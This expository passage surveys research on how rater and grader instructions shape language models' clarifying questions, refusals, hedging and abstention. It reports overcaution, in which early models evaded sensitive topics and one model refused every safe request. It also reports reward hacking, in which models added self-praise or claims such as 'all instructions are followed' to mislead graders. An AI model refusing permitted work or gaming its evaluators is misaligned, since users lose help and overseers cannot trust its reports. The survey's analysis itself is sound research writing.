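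Models trained on human feedback also asked questions and gave acknowledgments less often. Shaikh and colleagues tested Archangel, a set of Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant's data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit votes. After reinforcement learning, the rate of questions and acknowledgments was 7.0% lower on average and agreement with humans was 39.0% lower. After training directly on the preference pairs, they were 12.1% and 42.5% lower.

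These human datasets fit the hypothesis poorly. OpenAssistant told its contributors to ask when a request was unclear, and Reddit voters have no manager to stop them from favoring questions. Training on preferences can evidently make a model ask less often even without a ban on questions, although the datasets were mixed, so it is impossible to tell which contributed most.

### Judging only the next message

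Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that models could learn to guess instead of asking even without a rule against questions, because raters usually judge a single reply, where a question looks like an unfinished answer.

Suppose a request has three equally likely readings. A direct answer based on one of them satisfies the user a third of the time. A clarifying question doesn't satisfy the user at first, but it lets the model give a satisfactory answer 90% of the time on its next turn. A rater who sees only the first reply compares a one-in-three chance of a good answer with no answer, while someone who sees the whole conversation compares it with a 90% chance, less the inconvenience of replying to the question.

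Herlihy and colleagues express the same point as a difference between two goals. Let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $q$ the request, $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ the model's replies and $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ the user's messages in between. A good assistant would maximize the average usefulness of the whole conversation,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta, q, a_1, o_1, a_2, \ldots)\right],$$

but training on single replies maximizes only

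$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta, q, a_1)\right].$$

The value of a question lies almost entirely in the terms that the second expression leaves out.

Raters also judge on behalf of someone else. A rater who reads "Plan a trip for my family" has no trip in mind, so they can't tell when an itinerary is for the wrong country, which the real user would notice at once. Herlihy and colleagues add that the prompts in preference data may be clearer than ordinary users' prompts, which would give raters few chances to reward a clarifying question.

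They also suggest that raters who know they are being observed may give the verdicts they think the company expects. That is one way a ban on questions in written answers could carry over to raters' verdicts.

Herlihy and colleagues call their account a conjecture, and their experiments concern the behavior rather than its cause. They used a language model to sort 600 English requests from OpenAssistant by how much important information was missing. Over 23% were severely under-specified, meaning they would be hard to answer well without facts the user had left out. One user wrote, "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car", without naming the city.

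OpenAssistant's rule against prompts without a clear request evidently didn't keep such cases out. The parking request is clear about what the user wants but lacks the most important fact. The project's writers therefore had many occasions to ask a question, more than the guidelines alone would suggest. The share is also much higher than the share of InstructGPT prompts that OpenAI's raters marked as ambiguous, though the two tests were different.

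GPT-4 answered most of these requests directly. When more information was missing, it more often asked a question or hedged by listing several answers for different circumstances, but direct answers were still far more common, even for severely under-specified requests.

The researchers then measured how much this hurt the user. They simulated users who each had up to four requirements for a movie but mentioned only some of them at first. A recommendation's score was the share of the requirements it met. A chatbot that began with a few questions scored zero on its first turn but had the higher score by the second, especially when the user had mentioned at most one requirement.

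Clarifying questions were also the shortest kind of reply on average. When very little information was available, direct answers were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extended lists. Some of an assistant's wordiness may come from its tendency to answer instead of asking.

In another test, the researchers told the chatbot to ask about important factors only if the user had not specified them. It then asked questions when requests were vague and answered directly when they were complete, although it often asked more than three questions at once about the vaguest requests. The chatbot could recognize missing information but did not ask about it by default. The simulated users answered every question willingly and truthfully, so the benefits may be smaller with real people, some of whom would ignore the questions or leave.

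The single-turn explanation and the effort-rule hypothesis make different predictions. If raters mark questions down because they can't see what happens next, showing them the next turn should remove most of the preference for direct answers. If they do it because a manager has told them that questions are a form of shirking, they should keep doing it even when they can see the rest of the conversation. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by varying both the rule and the number of turns that raters see. NVIDIA's instruction to assume that the conversation may continue is a simpler substitute for showing the next turn, but raters still have to imagine how useful the answer would be.

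### Judging the result of the question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect the same cause and propose a different way to collect judgments. Raters answer the model's clarifying question and read its next reply before deciding whether the exchange gave them what they wanted. Several raters, who may have read the request differently, do this for each prompt, and the response that satisfies the most raters is preferred.

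Zhang and colleagues prefer a direct answer when it satisfies as many people as a question would. They added this rule to prevent needless questions. Suppose two people ask who won the football championship, one meaning soccer and the other American football. A direct answer satisfies one of them and a good question satisfies both, so the question is preferred. If both mean soccer and the model knows the answer, either response satisfies both people, so the direct answer is preferred. The direct answer is also preferred if the model would be wrong whether or not it asked.

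The tie rule is an anti-shirking rule too, this time a deliberate one. Like the manager's ban, it gives no credit for a question that takes the place of work. But it penalizes only questions that don't improve the result, rather than all questions, so the model can still learn from the labels when a question is useful. The rule is an output criterion because Zhang and colleagues want the model itself to follow it.

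In the experiments, simulated users replaced raters. The researchers built them from datasets of real Google searches for which people had written the answers they considered correct. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 accepted answers each on average. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of accepted answers it found.

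| Model's behavior and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one direct answer | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus preferences based on results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, after supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
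| Asks or answers, plus preferences based on results | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among models that always asked a clarifying question, preferences based on the result of the question beat single-turn preferences by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The single-turn preferences came from an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons. It only had to choose among clarifying questions, so the comparison shows that it was poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. The comparison doesn't test the other part of the researchers' suspicion, that raters who see a single turn prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question.

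The models in the last two rows are closer to a real assistant because they could choose whether to ask. Llama 2 asked on 12% of the test questions before preference training and 56% afterward. The rate rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. The models learned to ask even though ties favored the direct answer, presumably because asking often changed the result.

They were worse at choosing when to ask. The Llama 2 model's choices matched human judgments of whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. It was better at recognizing when a direct answer would be enough (61.9% against 55.4%). A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask matched the human judgments 59.0% of the time but led to slightly worse answers.

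Asking also helped on questions that were not ambiguous. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it always asked and had learned from results. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer in general. But the simulated users may have given hints. They knew the correct answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer. Real users usually couldn't give such hints, because people tend to ask factual questions when they don't know the answer.

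### Coding agents in 2026

A wrong guess does more harm when an agent spends hours building software based on it. It may waste both computing time and the user's time, and the user may not discover the mistake until the program is finished.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with missing information. Agents could question a simulated user before starting, and automated tests checked their code. The paper describes current agents as brittle when instructions are incomplete, but it also found that extra questions can waste a user's effort without improving the code, because any useful information they bring in comes with irrelevant details that offset the gain. The manager therefore has some reason to be suspicious of questions even when nobody is shirking.

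In October 2026, *CONTRA* compared ways of deciding when a coding agent should ask questions, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent could ask up to five questions per task. Two methods that left the decision to the model often missed necessary questions. A third method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in their behavior. It asked many unnecessary questions. The paper's new method tries to identify the key questions and filter out the rest, and it struck the best balance between these two errors with all four models.

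Agents can learn to ask much more reliably. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions in a test called IN3. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The second figure is needed because an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on the first. The paper also reports that methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

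Some newer tests measure how well an agent asks questions when told to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) removes details from well-known programming exercises and instructs the agent to ask about anything ambiguous rather than guess. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents interview a simulated client before writing software and requires them to clarify critical details such as the expected inputs and outputs. An agent could do well on both tests and still guess when nobody has told it to ask, much as GPT-4 did with Herlihy and colleagues' vague requests.

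An agent that doesn't ask a question can still state its assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write a long answer, sorts responses to incomplete requests into three categories: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of having noticed the gap.

A ban on questions still allows raters to state their assumptions. A conscientious rater who has to answer "Plan a trip for my family" without asking anything can write, "I've assumed two adults, two children and a budget of $3,000." A model trained on such answers would learn to state its assumptions too. If a model guesses without stating them, the ban alone doesn't explain why. The raters may have been too rushed to state their assumptions, or their guidelines may have called for confident answers.

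### What the companies request

One guideline in OpenAI's Model Spec is headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the spec. Under the October version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025), context, background knowledge or a user's history can override them even if nobody explicitly asks for a change. A model could therefore ask fewer questions of a user who has always wanted immediate answers, even if that user never told it not to ask.

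OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style and adds a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. A model that uses this information well should need to ask less often, because it may already know who is in the user's family and where they went last year.

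Under the new version, a model that gets an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can and ask for clarification as needed (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). It should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection. Covering several meanings is close to what Herlihy and colleagues call hedging. In their movie experiment, hedging on the first turn produced recommendations that met fewer of the user's requirements than a direct answer did, because many of the options were irrelevant. Newer models may choose the options better, but the user still has to read them all.

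Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Under such a constitution, whether the model asks a question depends more on its own judgment of what would help.

Neither approach guarantees the behavior. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. When a model guesses where the Spec calls for a question, the training data may be responsible.

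## Rules about refusing and admitting ignorance

A rater who isn't allowed to stall by asking a question can still avoid a task by refusing it, writing "I don't know" or dodging. If the task is to say whether two prescription drugs are safe to take together, the rater could refuse with "I can't help with that", which withholds help the rater may be able to give. The rater could also admit ignorance with "I don't know", or dodge with "Everyone's health is different, and it's important to stay informed", which offers neither help nor a reason for not helping.

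A refusal, an admission of ignorance or an evasive answer takes seconds to write, while a proper answer to a question about two drugs means looking up both. But all three are sometimes right for an assistant. It should refuse to explain how to poison someone, and it should admit ignorance when a user wants the current price of a flight and it can't look that up. An evasive answer can be right when explaining exactly what makes a request dangerous would tell an attacker what to try next.

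A vendor that rejects every submission without an answer bans dodging, proper refusals and honest admissions of ignorance. If the client has already removed harmful requests from the prompts, the dataset loses few proper refusals. But it also loses every honest "I don't know", and raters have to replace these with guesses. LAION's guidelines for OpenAssistant prohibit both dodging and supplying facts an assistant couldn't know, such as the current weather.

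Raters under a ban could still write "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this partial abstention and counts it separately from full abstention, where the model attempts no answer.

### How Anthropic's raters came to reward evasion

The best-documented case of raters teaching a model to evade questions began with an instruction unrelated to shirking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' comparisons. Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In one task, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more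 harmful reply, so that the researchers could explore the model's weaknesses. For the red-teaming comparisons, training then treated the reply they had not chosen as the better one.

A canned refusal can hardly lose under this rule. If one reply discusses a sensitive subject and the other is "I can't answer that", a worker looking for harm will find more of it in the discussion. Bai and colleagues think such a refusal was probably enough to earn a very good score, and that it was easier to learn than being helpful, since the model only had to recognize a harmful request. Many early versions of the model gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

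Each conversation continued from the reply that workers chose as more harmful, so the data contained few good replies to harmful requests after the first turn. The researchers wanted a model that, like a hostage negotiator, explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it. Their data gave the model examples of what to avoid but none of this behavior.

The training did little to restrain the preference for evasion. Anthropic set $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.001. The smallest value in the earlier example was 0.1, with rewards on the same scale. Drift typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and the researchers suspected it was unnecessary.

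Rushed work may have made the problem worse. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data and were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations. A hurried worker can recognize a canned refusal at a glance but has to read a long answer to find any harm in it. Anthropic checked the quality of the workers' writing rather than their judgment, and later found that they agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of comparisons.

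The labels and the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning both contributed to the problem. The researchers partly solved it by adding more helpfulness prompts. Changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness let them train models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them.

### What changed with *Constitutional AI*

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. They attributed an earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable request, that assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. This time, the researchers told workers to choose the reply that explained its objection when two replies were equally harmless. They reported that the new assistant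 was "virtually never evasive".

The new instruction can't have been the cause, because workers followed it only when comparing trained models in tests. The new assistant learned about harm from a language model that applied written principles, without any human labels.

The Constitutional AI method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will help hack a neighbor's wifi if asked. The researchers have the model criticize its own reply as harmful or illegal and then rewrite it. After four rounds on each prompt, they fine-tune a new model on the rewritten replies. This model then writes pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the better reply in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers train the reward model, which they call a preference model, on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness.

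The researchers also trained an assistant in the old way for comparison, using the same prompts for reinforcement learning.

| | Old method | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for harmlessness | Crowdworkers, under the old instructions | A language model, following written principles |
| Labels for helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Model at the start of reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on rewritten replies |
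| Instruction to testers | Prefer explanations to evasion | Prefer explanations to evasion |
| Evasive replies | Often, on sensitive topics | Virtually never |

When asked for the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained the old way replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this." The new one encouraged women to pursue whatever career they were passionate about.

These assistants differ in both their harmlessness labels and their starting model, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The starting model probably mattered a great deal. None of the 32 principles used for rewriting and comparing replies mentions evasion, although some warn against preachy or overly reactive answers. But the helpful-only model had engaged with every request, and its rewritten replies were rarely evasive, so a model fine-tuned on them would seldom produce an evasive reply for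 the machine grader to choose. The old assistant's preference model, by contrast, was trained on the choices of workers who often saw a canned refusal next to a real answer.

The new instruction probably changed the testers' verdicts. Late in training, the old-method assistant's harmlessness scores fell in their comparisons, yet it kept becoming less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harm that the researchers had built from earlier ratings. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was growing more evasive and that testers marked it down for this. They also think the instruction explains why the gap in harmlessness between this assistant and a helpful-only one was much smaller than in the earlier work. The comparison with the earlier work is weaker evidence, because the testers now came from Surge AI instead of mainly Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and the underlying models had improved.

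The case therefore supports two links of the hypothesis separately. Workers who had to pick the more harmful reply produced labels that favored evasion, and a model trained on those labels was evasive. Workers who had to prefer explanations seem to have judged differently, but Anthropic did not report training a model on their judgments.

When the researchers trained the Constitutional AI assistant for too long, it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

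### How raters treat doubt

Anthropic's written advice to its helpfulness workers favored honest admissions of ignorance over invented answers. If a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, an invented fare of $317 is "a terrible response" that workers should never reward. "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" is a good response, though one that also gives a rough estimate is better. The advice also discouraged stalling. If a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, the assistant should not ask for a more detailed description of the pets, because it can begin helping without one.

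The preference models from the 2022 project still made some serious errors in favor of confident answers. In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is a fluent explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The preference models strongly favored the wrong explanation. This may have been because people wrote both replies and the models were trained only on machine-written text. Workers' labels may also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links.

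Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against doubt in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's and WebGPT. Expressions such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe" appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. If these expressions occurred independently in the two texts of a pair, a text without doubt beat a text with it about 53% of the time. Phrases of emphatic certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters liked plain statements best.

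A reward model trained on these datasets had a far stronger bias. When the researchers tested it on replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful replies implies a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. The reward model may be unreliable on such short replies, but a policy trained on its scores would learn to drop phrases such as "I think".

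Raters may have had good reason to prefer answers without hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to state how certain they were, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A rater who always picked the more accurate answer would reject many hedged ones. The researchers did not compare hedged and plain answers of equal accuracy in the preference data, so the raters' slight bias against hedging could be a preference for correct answers.

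It can be explained without an effort rule. Anthropic's advice asked for appropriate humility, much like the instruction that OpenAI suspected of making InstructGPT hedge too much.

People take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that expressed certainty. When a reply expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Users are therefore less likely to check a model's guess if the model doesn't hedge.

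### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident guessing without referring to raters' instructions. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got a different wrong date each time.

Some factual errors arise before any rater is involved. A language model can't infer a birthday from a pattern, and if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we'd expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want good scores on tests that reward guessing.

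Most of these tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, so it always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess earns

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.5,$$

and the model does better to abstain. More generally, let $p$ be the chance of being right and $t$ the confidence a test should require. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, guessing pays only if

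$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The table gives the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

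Kalai and colleagues want widely used tests to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can decide whether to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, but might still score it below a fair answer containing invented facts. Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong also give no credit for a clarifying question.

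Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under different scoring rules. They also cite evidence that learning from human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. But their argument shows that a developer could train a model to guess even if its raters had perfect instructions.

Raters have the same incentive to guess. If a vendor pays for a completed answer but not for an honest "I don't know", a rater earns more by guessing, unless the vendor catches errors and deducts pay for them. Google's ban on skipping went further by preventing raters from declining a task because they lacked the knowledge to do it.

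OpenAssistant's ranking rule, which places admitted ignorance below a correct answer and above a false one, works like a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Suppose raters who always know the truth compare a guess with "I don't know", and the reward model can't tell good guesses from bad ones. The guess then wins as often as it is right, so the reward favors abstaining when the guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 25% chance loses three comparisons out of four.

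If raters mistake a share $m$ of the wrong guesses for correct answers, however, the guess wins with probability

$$p + m(1-p).$$

A guess that is right 25% of the time wins 50% of the time when raters miss a third of the errors. If they miss half, it wins 62.5% of the time, and the reward favors guessing even though every rater obeyed the rule. A time limit that prevents fact-checking could therefore undo an instruction to value honesty.

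How models rank on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a machine grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models from 2025. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

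### Refusals and abstentions since 2025

How often models admit ignorance varies greatly with the type of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets and found that they abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer and almost never on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were no better at abstaining. More accurate models were better at abstaining on mathematics problems with missing information, but abstained less on questions about events after their training data ended.

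Reasoning models sometimes seem to recognize internally that a problem can't be solved but answer anyway, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports. A ban on "I don't know" would produce this pattern, because it changes what raters write without changing what the model can work out. So would tests that give no credit for abstaining.

Researchers can also directly change how readily a model abstains. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, they shifted the internal activity of five models along a direction associated with abstaining. The models fully abstained on only 4% to 16% of unanswerable questions when pushed away from abstaining, compared with 35% to 70% when pushed in a random direction. Four of the five abstained on 94% to 99% of answerable questions when pushed toward abstaining. Training could plausibly change the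 same tendency without changing what the model knows.

Models now rarely refuse harmless requests on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals in nine languages and found rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini-3-Flash.

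Anthropic's models, at least, refuse much more often in biology research than in other fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though the test had only 12 such prompts, each repeated five times. Across all the prompts, benign or not, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. A general rule for raters about refusing would not explain the difference between fields. A company's policy on dangerous biology is a more likely cause.

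Some refusals don't come from the assistant's own training. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A user would experience both as refusals, but only about a quarter of the total could reflect anything the assistant learned from raters.

Admissions of ignorance vary just as widely, even within one company. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and recorded how often they abstained when the correct answer was among the options. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did so 0.2% of the time, but ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% and the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention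 rose by only about five percentage points on average. The models therefore differed mostly in how readily they abstained whether or not the correct answer was present. A rule that OpenAI applied to all its raters could not account for the difference among its own models.

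## The same rules in rubrics for machine graders

Developers can check mathematical answers and code automatically, but not medical advice or essays. For tasks like these, they increasingly use machine graders that check each answer against a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how this extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, by splitting quality into criteria that a model can check.

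Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 items, labeling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model then graded the policy's answers. In one version, the reward was the share of the total weight that an answer earned,

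$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ was 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In another version, the grader read the whole list and gave a single score out of 10.

The second version worked best. On a set of medical conversations from the HealthBench test, it scored 35.9% with machine-written rubrics and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. A model trained by a grader with no rubric scored 23.9%. This method lets a company train an assistant without raters writing or comparing answers.

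### The model as the suspected shirker

According to the hypothesis, rules meant for human raters affect the model by accident. With a machine grader, the model in training does the work, and a rule against refusing, asking questions or padding is meant to change its behavior. The model doesn't get tired as a person does, but training can still teach it to shirk because it reinforces whatever scores well, including low-effort answers.

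In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for outcomes stopped writing out its reasoning, so its responses shrank almost to nothing. When the paper's own reward was used without its length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable. Developers therefore have good reason to write effort rules for models.

Two parts of the hypothesis still apply. A rule against a low-effort trick may also suppress honest behavior that resembles it, and people still write many of the rubrics, following rules meant to make them work carefully.

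### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI turned to machine graders partly because its instructions to human raters had caused problems. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that raters with vague instructions fall back on their own biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some raters favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

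A worse failure came from a gap in the instructions on how to do the job. For each prompt, raters sampled four replies from a model, scored them from 1 to 7 and tried to make the set diverse. The instructions didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among the low-scoring replies, and only about a third did. As a result, refusals appeared as good replies three times as often as they did as bad ones. The model trained on this data refused every safe request in OpenAI's test, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

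The researchers then replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt with one from a list of about 50 refusals. The retrained model no longer refused everything.

This is some of the best evidence that instructions about how raters should work can shape a model's behavior. The diversity requirement resembles an effort rule because it made raters resample instead of submitting four similar replies. But the harm came from what the instruction left out, and the researchers fixed the data directly without testing whether a better instruction would have been enough.

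They instead split the policy on refusals into simple yes/no statements called propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Response contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true, and rules rank the combinations. If a user requests malware, a brief apology and refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply containing the malware ranks lowest.

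The rules add to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is a probability from the grader. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ so that a better reply would score at least one point higher than a worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.4 and a judgmental one 1.0, and the grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 5% for the first and 95% for the second. If this is the only proposition, its weight must be about −1.8 or lower to put the polite refusal at least one point ahead.

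The researchers needed only 518 human-labeled replies to tune the grader's instructions. In the final comparison, evaluators from the research team judged replies without knowing which model wrote them.

| Safety training | Replies free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Raters' judgments, after the correction | 100% | 84.7% |
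| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Using the rules slightly reduced safety but avoided most of the needless refusals. On a smaller model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on raters' safety judgments also reduced needless refusals by about 16 percentage points.

A rule for this grader can depend on the request. A refusal is ideal when a user wants malware and unacceptable when a user asks "How can I kill a Python process?", which means stopping a program. Because a machine grader can read every prompt cheaply, the developer has less need for a blanket ban, but the grader has to be accurate enough. The smallest of OpenAI's four graders judged propositions correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest, and models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

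### Kimi K2's rules against self-praise

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the rules it used in part of the training of Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025. On open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 graded its own answers by comparing them in pairs. The core rules favored brief and relevant answers, natural conversation with a sensible use of follow-up questions, and a neutral tone without flattery.

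Two more rules were meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing better work. An answer could not open with a compliment such as "Good question!", and it could not include any explanation of why it was good or how it fulfilled the request.

Other developers have had the same trouble with self-praise. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Meta that began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead its grader. The researchers added two items to every rubric, one against artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem. *OPD Before RL* (October 2026) found that a grader could still give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Its stricter grader has to find supporting text in the answer before giving credit for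 content.

Moonshot warned that its rules may favor answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It attributed this to the rules against gaming, which forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" even when they are honest, and to the core rules, which reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. As a result, Kimi K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. Moonshot suggested that later versions of the rules could treat well-founded doubt more carefully.

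The two published rules against gaming don't mention hedging. Moonshot may have interpreted the ban on self-justification broadly, or its grader may have had more detailed instructions. Moonshot didn't publish a comparison of Kimi K2 with a version trained without these rules, so the warning is a prediction by people who knew the rules well. The grader could weigh many of the rules against its own judgment, which may have weakened the effect.

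The warning supports the idea that rules for raters can overreach, but it is not evidence that those rules affect a model, because no rater was involved in this part of the training. Moonshot wanted to stop a model from talking up its own work and expected this to suppress some honest statements about the work's limits too. Confidence can also rise without any rule about hedging, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length.

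A rubric can undervalue doubt even if it doesn't forbid expressing it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one case, a reply that falsely asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest reply. The false reply came from an attacker trying to exploit the rubric, so the case shows that guessing can score higher than honesty, but not how often a model in training would discover that.

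### Planting a preference in the grader

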